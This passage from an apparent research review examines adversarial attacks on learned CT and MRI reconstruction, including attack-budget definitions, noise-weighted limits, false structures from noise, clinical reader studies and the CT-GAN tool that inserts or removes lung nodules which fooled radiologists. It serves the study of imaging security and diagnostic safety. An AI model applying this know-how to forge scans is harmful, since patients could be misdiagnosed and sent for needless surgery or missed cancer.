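| Antun and colleagues | CT, MRI | Nothing fixed; the search penalises large changes | Stopped some MRI searches early | Varies |
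| Buğday and colleagues | MRI | Largest change to any value | Small enough to be invisible, large enough to insert the detail | One millionth, in data units |
| Morshuis and colleagues | MRI | L2 norm for each coil, relative to its data | Compared it with thermal noise | 0 to 2.5% |

A limit of 1 per cent of the range allows different changes from a limit of 1 per cent of the L2 norm. In a chest slice whose line integrals range up to 8, the first lets every ray change by 0.08. If the typical line integral is 4, the second allows only 0.04 per ray on average, but the attacker may concentrate the change on a few rays. Converting the CT budget of Genzel and colleagues into photons requires further assumptions, because their ellipses have brightness values between 0 and 1 and no physical density.

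Genzel and colleagues stopped increasing the maximum allowed change when TV no longer gave a "(subjectively)" acceptable result. This is a sensible way to compare networks with TV, because it covers the whole range in which TV is usable. It does not identify the smallest dangerous change, which could be far smaller than the change that makes TV images unacceptable.

Buğday and colleagues wanted changes that nobody could see in the image before the network processed it. They report that the changes were easier to spot in single-coil MRI scans than in multi-coil ones, so the same size limit did not make them equally hard to see in both. For CT, visibility in the sinogram is a poor criterion because radiologists almost never look at sinograms.

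### Why the largest change is not the most dangerous

Antun and colleagues attacked Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, and stopped the search at different points to obtain three changes of increasing size. The largest distorted the reconstruction so badly that they thought a clinician would dismiss it as physically impossible. The smallest was invisible when they added it to the original image, but it caused an error that was hard to dismiss.

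This is the researchers' own judgement from MRI, and they do not report asking clinicians. For Med-50, the CT network trained on patient images, they ran the search to its end, so they have no comparable series of smaller changes.

Their attack on another MRI network, AUTOMAP, shows a different way an error can escape notice. The damage looked like white noise, a common fault in MRI. As the changes grew, a small heart shape that the researchers had drawn into a brain image gradually disappeared. A reader might take such an image for an ordinary noisy scan and not suspect that a detail was missing.

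The chance that an attack misleads a reader is the product of two probabilities: that the false lesion appears, and that the reader then believes the image. A larger change raises the first and, beyond some point, lowers the second. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, use a score of this kind for attacks on AI models that read finished medical images and answer in text. Their combined score is roughly the attack's success multiplied by the similarity between the altered and original images. For one model, it changed with the budget as follows:

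| Largest change to a pixel (of 255 grey levels) | Success | Similarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Here, increasing the budget raised the attack's success more than it lowered similarity, so the largest budget still scored best. But software calculated the similarity score, and it may miss differences that a radiologist would notice.

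The localized CT attacks by Gandikota and colleagues changed every label at the smallest budget, so a larger budget could only do more damage.

An attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget, however. Larger budgets produce less believable images when the search rewards damage and ignores appearance. If the search also rewarded a normal-looking image, a larger budget could never make the best available attack worse. The early-stopping result is therefore a warning about how researchers measure danger, not evidence that an attacker with more freedom is less of a threat.

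### One per cent of the range in photons

To see what a budget of 1 per cent means physically, take the 0.08 from above and turn it back into photons. Raising p by 0.08 multiplies the expected count by e^(−0.08), or 0.923, so the attacker removes 7.7 per cent of the photons on that ray. The table compares this loss with the photon noise, √N, for water and the 4,096 photons per detector cell in LoDoPaB-CT, and then repeats two rows for 100,000 photons:

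| Photons sent | Water in the path | p | Photons detected | Photons removed | Noise, in photons | Removed ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5 cm | 1 | 1,507 | 116 | 39 | 3.0 |
| 4,096 | 25 cm | 5 | 28 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| 4,096 | 35 cm | 7 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 5 cm | 1 | 36,788 | 2,828 | 192 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 25 cm | 5 | 674 | 52 | 26 | 2.0 |

How large a 1 per cent budget is relative to the noise depends on the dose and the patient's thickness. At the lower dose, it is three times the noise for a ray that passes through little tissue and less than half the noise for one that passes through a lot. At the higher dose, it is 15 times the noise for the ray through little tissue, and even a simple check of neighbouring detector cells could reveal a change that large.

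On the thickest ray in the table, the limit allows a change of a third of a photon. Simulated counts are whole numbers, so the smallest possible change is one photon, which would move p on this ray by about 0.3, nearly four times the limit. Some of the altered sinograms must therefore contain values that no simulated count could produce. This matters less for most hospital scanners, which measure the total energy reaching a detector cell instead of counting single photons.

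Tying the limit to the range also lets a single ray change the limit for all the others. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Leuschner and colleagues replaced every count of zero in LoDoPaB-CT with 0.1 photons. A ray with one photon has p = 8.3, but a ray with 0.1 has p = 10.6. If the lowest count in a slice is zero instead of one, the range is 28 per cent larger, and so is the change allowed on every ray. Larger patients also have higher maximum values of p, so the attacker can make larger changes to the rays that pass through little tissue.

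### A limit that follows the noise

A better limit would allow larger changes on noisy rays and smaller ones on precise rays. The standard model of the noise, which *A Joint-Parameter Estimation and Bayesian Reconstruction Approach to Low-Dose CT* also uses, adds the random arrival of photons to a roughly constant electronic noise in the detector. Li, Niu and colleagues (2015), in *An Efficient Augmented Lagrangian Method for Statistical X-Ray CT Image Reconstruction*, give the resulting variance of p on ray i as

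σᵢ² = (e^pᵢ / I₀) · [1 + (e^pᵢ / I₀) · (σₑ² − 1.25)]

where I₀ is the number of photons sent and σₑ² is the variance of the electronic noise. In their simulation, I₀ is 100,000 and σₑ² is 11. With these values, the part in square brackets raises the variance by only 1.4 per cent at p = 5 but by 29 per cent at p = 8, where few photons are left.

The noise-weighted size of a change δ is then η, with

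η² = Σ δᵢ² / σᵢ²

and the budget is an upper limit on η. A researcher who prefers a separate limit for each ray can require |δᵢ| ≤ k·σᵢ for some chosen k. The weights need no new measurements. Statistical reconstruction algorithms, such as the one in *Statistical Interior Tomography via L1 Norm Dictionary Learning*, already divide each ray's error by its variance so that precise rays count for more.

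Limiting the change before the logarithm does not solve the problem. In its CT experiment, *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* adds training noise of one strength to the measured intensities, before they become values of p. A fixed change in intensity has its greatest effect on p where little radiation gets through. Suppose that each type of limit equals the noise at p = 1. In multiples of the noise on the ray, the limits at p = 5 are:

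| Type of limit | At p = 1 | At p = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every ray, after the logarithm | 1 | 0.14 |
| Same for every ray, before the logarithm | 1 | 7.4 |
| Proportional to each ray's noise | 1 | 1 |

The first type is too strict on thick rays and the second too loose, by the same factor of 7.4.

#### What the weighted size means

If the noise on different rays is independent, η also measures how well the best linear method can tell altered data from unaltered data of the same patient. *Constructing efficient channels for ideal observers using the conjugate gradient method* (2026) describes this method, the Hotelling observer, which separates two kinds of data with the highest signal-to-noise ratio any linear method can reach. Here that ratio is exactly η, so it is 13 for the lesion projection in the earlier example, which reached 13 times the noise with 1,000 views.

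By this measure, the localized attacks on lung nodules were not small. The typical change to a ray was only about an eighth of its noise, but there are 513,000 rays. If the noise is roughly equal on all of them, η is about √513,000 / 8, or 90. Someone who knew the pattern and had the patient's clean data for comparison would almost certainly detect the change.

A hospital would know neither. It might check only whether the data are noisier than expected, and a change an eighth the size of the noise raises the total variance by just 1/64, or 1.6 per cent. To notice the change, the hospital would have to predict its scanner's noise variance to within 1.6 per cent. The same change can therefore be obvious or undetectable, depending on what the checker knows.

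A budget based only on noise also measures only whether the altered data could be another scan of the same patient in the same position. A hospital wants to know whether the data could be a scan of any real patient, and a full lesion projection passes that test however large the lesion is. The Hotelling calculation can account for this by adding the variation between patients to the variation from noise, so that changes resembling normal differences in anatomy count as smaller. Estimating the variation between patients for half a million measurements would require a very large collection of scans, or a simplified description of them.

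In *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems*, Sánchez (2015) simulated breast CT and calculated how large a speck of calcium must be for the Hotelling observer to find it in 95 per cent of trials. At the same X-ray exposure, the speck had to be about 60 micrometres in a breast 10 cm across and 100 micrometres in one 16 cm across. Even with the weights, one value of η therefore allows a larger false speck in a larger patient. This is reasonable because a real speck would also be harder to see there.

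A change that is small by the scanner's standards may still disrupt a reconstruction algorithm. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction*, Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build and tune 26 reconstruction methods, then added random noise to simulated breast scans at a level of 100,000 photons per ray. They call this noise mild, about 1 to 2 per cent on the thickest ray. The method that had been best on noise-free data became no better than FBP, while a learned primal-dual method rose from the middle of the ranking to the top. Retraining on data with the same noise restored much of the old ranking. A study that reports an attack budget should therefore also report the noise in the training data, so that readers can tell whether the attack found a rare weakness or took the network outside the conditions it was built for.

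### What a clinical test would need

Noise weighting improves researchers' judgement of whether a change to the projection data is small. To judge the change in the images, researchers need people to look at them and need to define beforehand what the attack should produce.

A target lesion described only as "malignant-looking" is too vague to reproduce. The researchers should state its diameter, density in Hounsfield units (HU) and type of border, then measure the reconstruction to check whether it has them. Testing a graded series of lesions would show where the attack stops working. The test object in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* is a useful model. Its inserts are 3 to 7 mm across, with contrasts of 45 and 55 HU, and it was scanned at eight dose levels.

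A nodule that cuts through a blood vessel without displacing it, or lies half inside a rib, would look wrong even if its density were realistic. The surrounding anatomy should also keep its normal texture and sharpness. Measuring the average error outside the lesion is a weak substitute for checking this, because a single streak pointing at the lesion could reveal the attack while barely changing the average.

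**Neighbouring slices.** Radiologists scroll through the slices of a scan. When slices are 1 mm apart, a round 10 mm nodule appears in about ten of them, growing and then shrinking, whereas a blood vessel continues. Researchers could not use the attacks on LoDoPaB-CT to test whether a false lesion follows this pattern, because the dataset treats each slice as a separate flat scan. More than 45 per cent of its slices are over 5 mm from the next. A real attack would also have to work on a spiral scan, where one set of measurements affects several slices.

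Radiologists should see a mixture of unaltered healthy scans, scans with real lesions, attacked scans, and scans with a full lesion projection added. Comparing the last two groups would show whether an unstable algorithm gives the attacker any advantage over writing the lesion into the data. Adding random noise of the same weighted size as the attack to healthy scans would show whether the attack's pattern matters. Readers should first report the scans as usual, without knowing that some are false, and then say whether anything looks artificial.

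The test also needs enough images. If readers have to pick the false lesion from a pair, guessing gives 50 per cent correct. With 100 independent pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and halving it takes 400 pairs. A few convincing images therefore can't show that radiologists are unable to tell the difference. Sánchez had eight people make paired choices like these to compare human performance with the Hotelling observer, but their task was to find a faint signal, not to judge whether it was real.

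Two scans of the same patient taken a few minutes apart always differ, so researchers can judge whether a change is small by comparing it with that difference. They should compare the images rather than the projection data, because a slight movement can change the data substantially without creating a false lesion. For example, if a round body of water 300 mm across moves sideways by 1 mm, p changes by 0.023 on a ray 75 mm from the centre, more than twice what the 10 mm lesion in the earlier example adds. A limit equal to the total difference in data between repeat scans would therefore permit almost any false lesion.

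The comparison is more useful in the images. Researchers could count how often readers report a nodule in only one of two repeat scans, and measure how much a real nodule's measured diameter and density vary between the scans. If the diameter normally varies by 1 mm, an attack that enlarges a nodule by 1 mm does not change anything a doctor could rely on.

Morshuis and colleagues came close to this idea by setting a separate limit on movement. They rotated knee scans by up to 5 degrees, in steps of a tenth of a degree, and looked for the most harmful angle. In one case, a rotation of 4.9 degrees made a slightly sprained ligament look so fuzzy in the U-Net's image that a reader might have diagnosed a tear. The same rotation had a negligible effect on the image from complete data. These rotations did less damage than computed noise, as expected when the attacker can choose only one angle, but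 a patient could produce them by accident.

A full test would give a range of change sizes, from the smallest at which readers report the lesion to the largest at which they still accept the rest of the image. If the change needed to make readers report the lesion is so large that they reject the rest of the image, the attack fails on people even when it succeeds on a classifier.

### What people have rated so far

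Researchers have carried out parts of such a test, mostly in separate fields:

| Requirement | Nearest existing work |
|---|---|
| Stated size and density | Huang and colleagues used a 6 mm, 200 HU lesion, but tried to hide it |
| Position that fits the anatomy | A radiologist chose positions for the Mayo Clinic's inserted liver lesions |
| Blinded comparison | Four doctors scored real and inserted nodules in random order for Ma and colleagues |
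| Radiologist's view of attacked images | Morshuis and colleagues, for selected MRI examples |
| Natural variation as a limit | Morshuis and colleagues, for thermal noise and rotation |

A senior radiologist working with Morshuis and colleagues read knee scans reconstructed from an eighth of the usual measurements, with a 2 per cent attack. In one scan, the patient had a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, but the U-Net's image suggested an acute injury and the unrolled network's suggested an old tear. In another, the attack made a ruptured ligament look more even, and a reader might have missed the rupture. These readings are better evidence of clinical harm than a fall in PSNR. However, the researchers describe them as a qualitative analysis of examples, so they don't establish a rate of misdiagnosis or an attack size below which readers are safe.

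Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards human ratings, but in other settings. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) has a design that radiology could copy. The researchers recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 pictures of birds, made up of ten photographs in their original form and with attacks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels out of 255. They wanted to measure how often people notice the change at each attack size. A CT version would show radiologists reconstructed scans and ask about the lesion as well as the alteration.

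Ghosh and colleagues had human raters score how well their altered medical images preserved image quality, along with the effect on the model's diagnosis. Their attack changes the background of a finished image and is meant to leave the appearance of the disease unchanged, so the ratings can't show whether a false lesion is believable. Buğday and colleagues marked the suspicious areas in their reconstructions themselves, knowing which images they had attacked.

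None of these studies uses radiologists' ratings to set a limit on the size of changes to CT projection data. The lesion-insertion experiments come closest, but they cover only one size of change, the full lesion projection.

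## False structures that appear without an attacker

Every CT scan contains random noise, and in many of the attacks described so far, the noise was larger than the attacker's change. If noise could form the same harmful patterns by chance, patients' scans would already show false lesions without an attacker.

### Random noise and computed changes

Call the harmful pattern v and scale it so that its L2 norm is 1. Suppose that each of the m measurements has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. The total size of the noise is then about σ√m. The part of it that lies along v is

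n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + nₘvₘ

and this sum has a standard deviation of only σ, because the squares of the v values add up to 1. Random noise therefore puts about 1/√m of its size along any one direction, while an attacker can put everything there. The CT test by Genzel and colleagues had m = 21,780 measurements, which makes the share about 1/148. If a change of 1 per cent of the data's norm along v is enough to draw a false ellipse, random noise would typically have to be about one and a half times as large as the data to do the same.

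How likely noise alone is to create a false lesion depends on the number of views. Along any chosen pattern, noise typically has a noise-weighted size η of 1, regardless of the number of measurements. The 10 mm example lesion has an η of about 13 with 1,000 views, which noise will almost never reach, but only about 3 with 60 views, which noise will sometimes reach.

The 1/√m argument also assumes that only one direction is harmful. If the harmful patterns fill k of the m dimensions, about √(k/m) of the noise's size falls within them, or a tenth if 1 per cent of the dimensions are harmful. With a single harmful direction and more than 10,000 measurements, an attack would cause at least a hundred times as much error as random noise of the same size. In the MRI experiments of Genzel and colleagues, the ratio was only about four to eight. For a roughly linear method, one would expect this ratio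 if 2 to 6 per cent of all directions were equally harmful. But the ratio covers errors of every kind, including blur and speckle, and far fewer directions may produce something that looks like a lesion.

Gottschling and colleagues prove that random noise has a nonzero chance of producing a harmful change, because such changes fill a small ball around the data. Buğday and colleagues read the claim that hallucinations are "not rare events" to mean only that their probability is above zero. This guarantee is weak in high dimensions. With 21,780 measurements, the noise has less than a one in 10^3,000 chance of landing in a ball whose radius is half the noise's typical size, even if the ball is centred where the noise is most likely to land. The radius that the proof guarantees also shrinks with the smallest singular value of A, which is 1 in the MRI model of Gottschling and colleagues but close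 to zero in CT.

The actual harmful region may be much larger than the guaranteed ball. In the earlier example of a network that can produce only two images, half of all possible readings lie past the switching point and give the wrong image. The risk there depends on how far the patient's data lie from the switching point, compared with the noise in that one direction.

Gottschling and colleagues make a stronger argument about disturbances that are not random, such as a patient's movement. These have structure, so the 1/√m estimate does not apply to them, and they are hard to model in advance. Adding random noise to harmful changes also does not reliably remove the artefacts they cause. When the researchers added noise half as large as the harmful changes to the data for AUTOMAP, an MRI network, the artefacts remained. CT has its own structured disturbances, including beam hardening and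 scattered X-rays.

### Noise that a network was not trained on

Ordinary noise can also harm a network in a cruder way, with no need for a rare pattern. The July 2026 comparison by Maier and colleagues, in which mild noise overturned the ranking of 26 methods, shows how large the effect can be. The original training data for the breast scans contained no noise at all. The scores give the share of FBP's error that each method removed on 200 test scans, so 0 means no better than FBP and 1 means a perfect image:

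| Method | Noise-free data | Noisy data, same network | Noisy data, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best supervised denoiser | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| ITNet (unrolled network) | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Learned primal-dual | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TV | 0.36 | 0.51 | No training |
| Hand-designed smoothing filter | 0.28 | 0.84 | No training |

Scores can rise with noise because FBP itself gets worse. The networks' ranking on noise-free data barely predicted their ranking on noisy data (rank correlation 0.04). After retraining, the correlation rose to 0.61, so most of the collapse came from the mismatch between training and test data, not from the networks' design.

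Learned primal-dual was the best method here but the most fragile under the attacks of Gandikota and colleagues. The two groups used different scanner geometries and trained their own networks, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference is a good reason not to treat a test with random noise as a test of security.

The denoiser's failure is also a poor example of a false lesion. In one case, its SSIM fell from 0.999 to 0.301, with errors across the whole field of view, and a radiologist would hardly mistake such an image for a normal scan. Maier and colleagues did not count lesions or ask anyone to read the images.

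### What the data determine and what the algorithm supplies

A false structure can come from the measurements, through noise or streaks, or from the assumptions an algorithm uses to fill the gaps. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, proposed a way to separate the two. They split every image into a part that the scanner measures reliably and a remainder:

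u = u_meas + u_null

The first part contains the patterns whose singular values exceed a chosen cut-off. The second contains the remaining patterns, about which the data give little or no stable information. In the two-pixel scanner described earlier, the sum of the pixels belongs to the first part and their difference to the second. If the true image is (5, 5) and an algorithm returns (6, 4), the total of 10 comes from the data and the difference of 2 comes from the algorithm.

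Bhadra and colleagues then define two error maps. The first compares the measured part of the reconstruction with a plain inversion of the data that uses only the reliable patterns, so it requires no knowledge of the patient. The second subtracts the true u_null from the reconstructed u_null wherever the reconstructed one is nonzero. This map isolates the algorithm's own errors, but a researcher can compute it only in a simulation, where the true image is known.

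The researchers tested the method on simulated MRI with a third of the usual data. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 images of adult brains and compared it with TV and with deep image prior, which fits an untrained network to each scan. On 69 adult images, the U-Net had the smallest errors of this kind and recovered fine detail that the other two methods smoothed away. On 69 images of children with epilepsy, taken on different machines, the U-Net lost its advantage and produced false structures.

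One finding supports separating errors by their source. All three methods produced the same distinct false structure in an image of one adult brain, and it appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the map of errors introduced by the algorithm. The likely cause was the disturbance that the researchers had added to the data. The ordinary error map alone would not have distinguished this structure from one created by the network.

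The split is a limited measure of false lesions. It counts missing details as hallucinations as well as added ones, which is why TV scored badly for smoothing. The cut-off is also a matter of choice. Abo Oraig (2026), in *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, calculated the singular values for a small CT model with 784 pixels and 20 views. Only 79 dimensions were completely invisible to the scanner, but with a cut-off at 5 per cent of the largest singular value, the poorly measured part grew to 319 dimensions. The singular values showed no natural boundary between the two.

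Abo Oraig trained a network on handwritten digits and used it to reconstruct pictures of clothing. The network made larger errors than total variation (TV) reconstruction, and 93 per cent of the extra error was in patterns that the scanner had measured fairly well. A reconstruction algorithm can therefore distort well-measured patterns as well as invent details that the data leave undetermined.

#### Diffusion models

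Diffusion models have the most freedom to add false structures. In their benchmark, Shi and colleagues split some reconstructions from 40 noise-free views in the same way and measured how much of each image lay in the null space. The DPS method, which only nudges the image towards the data at each stage, often left more of the image there than ReSample, which repeatedly solves for an image that fits the data. PGDM, which uses an approximate inverse of A, came between them.

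Fitting the data more strictly does not always help, however. With 80 noisy views, ReSample also fitted the noise and amplified features that looked like noise. The opposite failure is an image that hardly depends on the patient's data. On the medical scans, the method DMPlug scored 25.77 decibels with 40 noise-free views and 25.78 with 20 noisy ones, which suggests that it relied mainly on its training.

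A researcher can also run one of these methods several times and see where the images differ. In ten runs of the MCG method on the same real measurement, the images differed most near the edges of structures. This helps locate uncertain areas, but all the runs can produce the same false result if the training images make it likely. Shi and colleagues did not count false lesions, and their medical test data came from a single patient, so the benchmark measures how much content the algorithm supplies but not how much of it resembles disease.

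### Counting false lesions in chest slices

Abo Oraig's study, published in November 2026, counts false structures. It compares FBP and TV with a learned prior, a small network trained to remove noise from CT slices. The reconstruction alternates between a step that improves the fit to the measured data and a pass through the network. The test set was 40 slices from LoDoPaB-CT, one per patient, with 30, 60 or 120 views and three doses: the dataset's usual 4,096 photons per detector cell, a quarter of that, and a tenth of that.

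To measure detection, Abo Oraig inserted four soft-edged blobs into each slice. The blobs had standard deviations of 1.4 or 2.9 mm, and their centres were about 240 HU denser than their surroundings. Each location's score was the average brightness of a disc minus that of the ring around it.

The same formula served to find false blobs in slices without inserted lesions. A false blob is a local peak that scores at least as high as a complete inserted lesion would on an empty background, where the reference image has nothing within two pixels that scores even a quarter as much. The table gives the average number per image, with TV run for 300 steps. The geometric images are 20 drawings of ellipses, rectangles and stripes or checks, which look nothing like the network's training slices:

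| Images | Views | Dose | FBP | TV | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest slices | 30 | Full | 5.78 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| Chest slices | 30 | Quarter | 9.78 | 6.06 | 0.75 |
| Chest slices | 120 | Full | 26.79 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Chest slices | 120 | Quarter | 5.79 | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| Geometric | 30 | Full | 31.60 | 83.90 | 24.48 |
| Geometric | 30 | Quarter | 15.48 | 30.20 | 16.50 |
| Geometric | 120 | Full | 118.68 | 32.08 | 50.30 |
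| Geometric | 120 | Quarter | 8.72 | 3.18 | 12.75 |

On chest slices, the learned prior produced far fewer false blobs than FBP. Compared with TV, it produced significantly more in three of the nine combinations of views and dose, significantly fewer in three, and about the same number in the other three.

FBP's count of 26.79 false blobs looks odd because it comes from the best data in the table. Abo Oraig tuned the FBP filter separately for each condition to give the highest PSNR, and with good data this led to a sharper filter, which probably let more fine noise through. The number of false blobs therefore depends on the settings as well as the method. On the geometric images with 30 views, TV produced two to three times as many false blobs as FBP, even though it uses no training and suits images with flat areas.

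#### Where the strongest blobs came from

Abo Oraig also looked at the strongest false blobs in the chest slices reconstructed from 60 views. Most appeared at the same place in the FBP, TV and learned images. FBP uses no training images, so these blobs evidently came from the data, through noise or streaks caused by missing views. Only a few looked specific to the network, such as a crescent in one slice.

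This is fairly good evidence, with one weakness. Both TV and the learned method started from the FBP image, and the learned method ran for at most 12 steps in the main experiments. A blob in the starting image could therefore have remained in the result, even if more steps would have removed it. Starting from a blank image would test this. Repeating the scan with fresh noise would distinguish blobs caused by noise from those caused by missing views.

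The low false-lesion counts for TV and the learned prior also make these methods look better than they are. With 60 views at full dose, they kept only 7 to 32 per cent of an inserted lesion's contrast, compared with 31 to 67 per cent for FBP. This loss of contrast reduces false lesions but also hides real ones. A false blob was counted only if it scored as high as a lesion at full contrast, and most real lesions in the same images would not have scored that high.

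TV images had a PSNR 0.8 to 2.3 decibels higher than FBP images, but the formula separated slices with and without lesions less reliably in TV images than in FBP ones in all nine conditions. It did so more reliably in the learned prior's images than in TV images in all nine, but never significantly more reliably than in FBP images.

A network can produce more false structures than a conventional method when the images it reconstructs differ from its training data. When Abo Oraig used the network trained on digits to reconstruct clothing, it produced 0.43 false lesions per image, compared with 0.03 for TV. On the geometric images at a quarter of the dose with 120 views, the CT network added about four false blobs per image to those in the FBP version, whereas on chest slices it had removed about four. An unusual patient differs much less from the training data than a drawing of rectangles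 does, so these results indicate the direction of the effect but not how often it would occur in patients.

"False" here means absent from the reference slices, which are themselves reconstructions, and no radiologist saw any of the images. Abo Oraig chose several of the analyses after seeing earlier results, and says that 40 slices with one random noise sample each can't rule out rare false structures. The count also doesn't measure appearance, so it could miss a network turning a streak that a radiologist would ignore into a smooth, round spot at the same place.

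### Evidence from scanners in use

Hospitals already use learned reconstruction, so if it often invents lesions, radiologists reading its images should report more false positives. In the most useful trial, reported in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (2025), Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases three times in quick succession, at the standard dose and at about 54 and 36 per cent of it. They reconstructed each scan with GE's hybrid iterative method and with its TrueFidelity network at the highest strength. Two experienced radiologists read the images in random order without knowing the dose or the method. A third decided which lesions were real, using the standard-dose scans and the patients' earlier and later imaging.

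| Dose | False positives, iterative | False positives, learned | Lesions found of 348, iterative | Lesions found of 348, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25 | 21 | 289 | 289 |
| Medium | 15 | 18 | 222 | 227 |
| Low | 24 | 20 | 201 | 205 |

Readers marked a total of 64 false positives on the iterative images and 59 on the learned images. These were real anatomy, such as blood vessels, bile ducts and patches of fat, that the readers had mistaken for lesions. Nothing in the results suggests that TrueFidelity created false lesions at a noticeable rate.

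The trial can't rule out a low rate of false lesions created by the network. Njølstad and colleagues chose the sample size to compare how many lesions the readers found, and they report no statistical test for false positives. Even if the network created no false lesions in the 44 patients, the true rate could be as high as about one patient in 15. All the patients already had cancer in the liver, so the trial provides little evidence about false alarms in healthy people.

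Missed lesions were a much larger problem. At the low dose, the learned images had less noise than the standard-dose iterative images (8.8 HU in the liver compared with 11.2), but the radiologists found 205 lesions in them instead of 289.

Other reader studies support this but give less detail about false positives. In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, readers searched for lesions in images of realistic test objects, so the researchers knew the right answers. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and is lowered by false alarms as well as misses. The AUC was 0.724 for Canon's AiCE network, 0.696 for iterative reconstruction and 0.671 for FBP. If AiCE had often created convincing false lesions, its AUC should have been lower.

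A count of detected lesions alone is weaker evidence. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* reports that one of two readers found significantly more lesions with TrueFidelity than with the iterative method. A network that created false lesions would also raise this count, so the result is reassuring only to the extent that other examinations confirm the extra lesions.

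MRI studies show how hard it would be to detect a small effect from learned reconstruction. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers made 39, 72 and 133 false-positive marks on the same set of images. Switching from one learned method to another changed each reader's total by only 23 to 33. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 33 studies, found that most studies of cancer-suspicion scores reported good agreement between learned and conventional images, but one found significantly higher scores with learned reconstruction.

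#### Errors that look right

Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have argued that counting errors is not enough. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person or program using the output. A hallucination is "impactful" if it harms performance on the task and "benign" if it has no significant effect. Under this definition, a streak that any radiologist recognises as a scanner fault is not a hallucination, however much harm it does. A false structure that a specialist easily recognises as a fault can still be a hallucination for a trainee.

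Bhadra and colleagues define a hallucination by its origin, whereas Granstedt and colleagues define it by its effect on the user. A round blob that noise produces in an FBP image is not a hallucination under the first definition, because the algorithm did not supply it, but it could be under the second, because a reader may find it entirely plausible. Plausibility matters more for the risk of a wrong diagnosis, but origin matters more for choosing a remedy, since a better network won't remove a blob that is already in the data.

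Granstedt and colleagues conclude that a device using AI could lead to worse outcomes than a conventional one even if it makes fewer harmful errors, because plausible errors get past the people who would normally catch them. They illustrate this with a mock diagram rather than data. In their real CT example, a network sharpened an image whose resolution had been reduced fourfold, and added two loops of bowel and some features resembling plaque. These additions looked natural, and only a comparison with the original image revealed that they were false. A network is much more likely to add false structures after such a severe loss of resolution than in an ordinary scan.

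Granstedt and colleagues cite only one publication as clinical confirmation that false structures can mislead a diagnosis, a 2024 paper on MRI by Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues. It describes how learned reconstruction of an accelerated joint scan inserted a false cartilage delamination, an injury in which cartilage separates from the bone. The FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices, but in their discussion of imaging, Granstedt and colleagues cite no such report of a CT scanner creating a false lesion. A lack of reports would be weak evidence of safety, because a hospital that makes only one reconstruction of a scan has nothing to compare it with and would probably record a false lesion created this way as an ordinary false positive.

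## What doctors do with a false lesion and what it costs patients

A false lesion harms a patient only if a doctor believes it and acts on it. No published attack study appears to have altered CT projection data, reconstructed the images and asked radiologists to make a diagnosis from them. The closest evidence comes from researchers who edited already reconstructed images and asked radiologists to diagnose from those.

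### Nodules added to finished scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) introduced a program that automatically adds lung nodules to a patient's CT scan or removes them. The program edits the finished images, not the projection data, so the experiment shows how doctors respond to a convincing false nodule but not whether a reconstruction algorithm would produce one.

The program cuts a small cube out of the lung scan, blanks out the middle and uses a neural network to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. This network is one of the two that make up a generative adversarial network (GAN). During training, the second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the first learns to produce images that the second mistakes for real. Mirsky and colleagues trained the version that adds disease on 169 real nodules, 10 to 16 mm across, which they flipped,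 shifted and rotated to make 11,323 examples. Because they trained it only on nodules, it fills every gap with one. Another version, trained on spots under 3 mm, fills the gap with nearly normal lung. Rescaling blurs the cube, so the program adds noise similar to the scan's before pasting the cube back.

The researchers hired three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. In the first trial, each diagnosed 80 complete chest scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. Thirty had added nodules, 30 had lost all their nodules, and 20 were untouched, half of them from patients with cancer. The researchers then revealed the attack and asked the radiologists to find the fakes in 20 more scans, five of each kind. The attack still misled them this often:

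| | Added nodules diagnosed as cancer | Patients with nodules removed judged healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning (90 readings of each kind) | 99% | 94% |
| After the warning (15 readings of each kind) | 60% | 87% |

The same radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans in the first trial, so carelessness can't explain the result. When the researchers asked afterwards, only one radiologist said they had noticed anything odd, which was some noise where a nodule had been.

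The paper's figures don't all agree. The paper also gives 70 and 90 per cent after the warning. Those figures fit an average that includes the study's cancer-detection software as a fourth reader, wrong every time. For removals before the warning, the paper's detailed table works out at 90 per cent, not 94.

The figures after the warning are much less certain than the earlier ones, because 60% is only nine of 15 readings. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would probably not change the results, because the three agreed closely in the first trial. But they agreed less once they knew about the attack, when one of them noticed a pattern that revealed several fakes.

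The radiologists' advice matters more for patients than their detection rate. They agreed that all the added nodules needed follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or biopsy. The most experienced of the three gave the false cancers the highest malignancy ratings.

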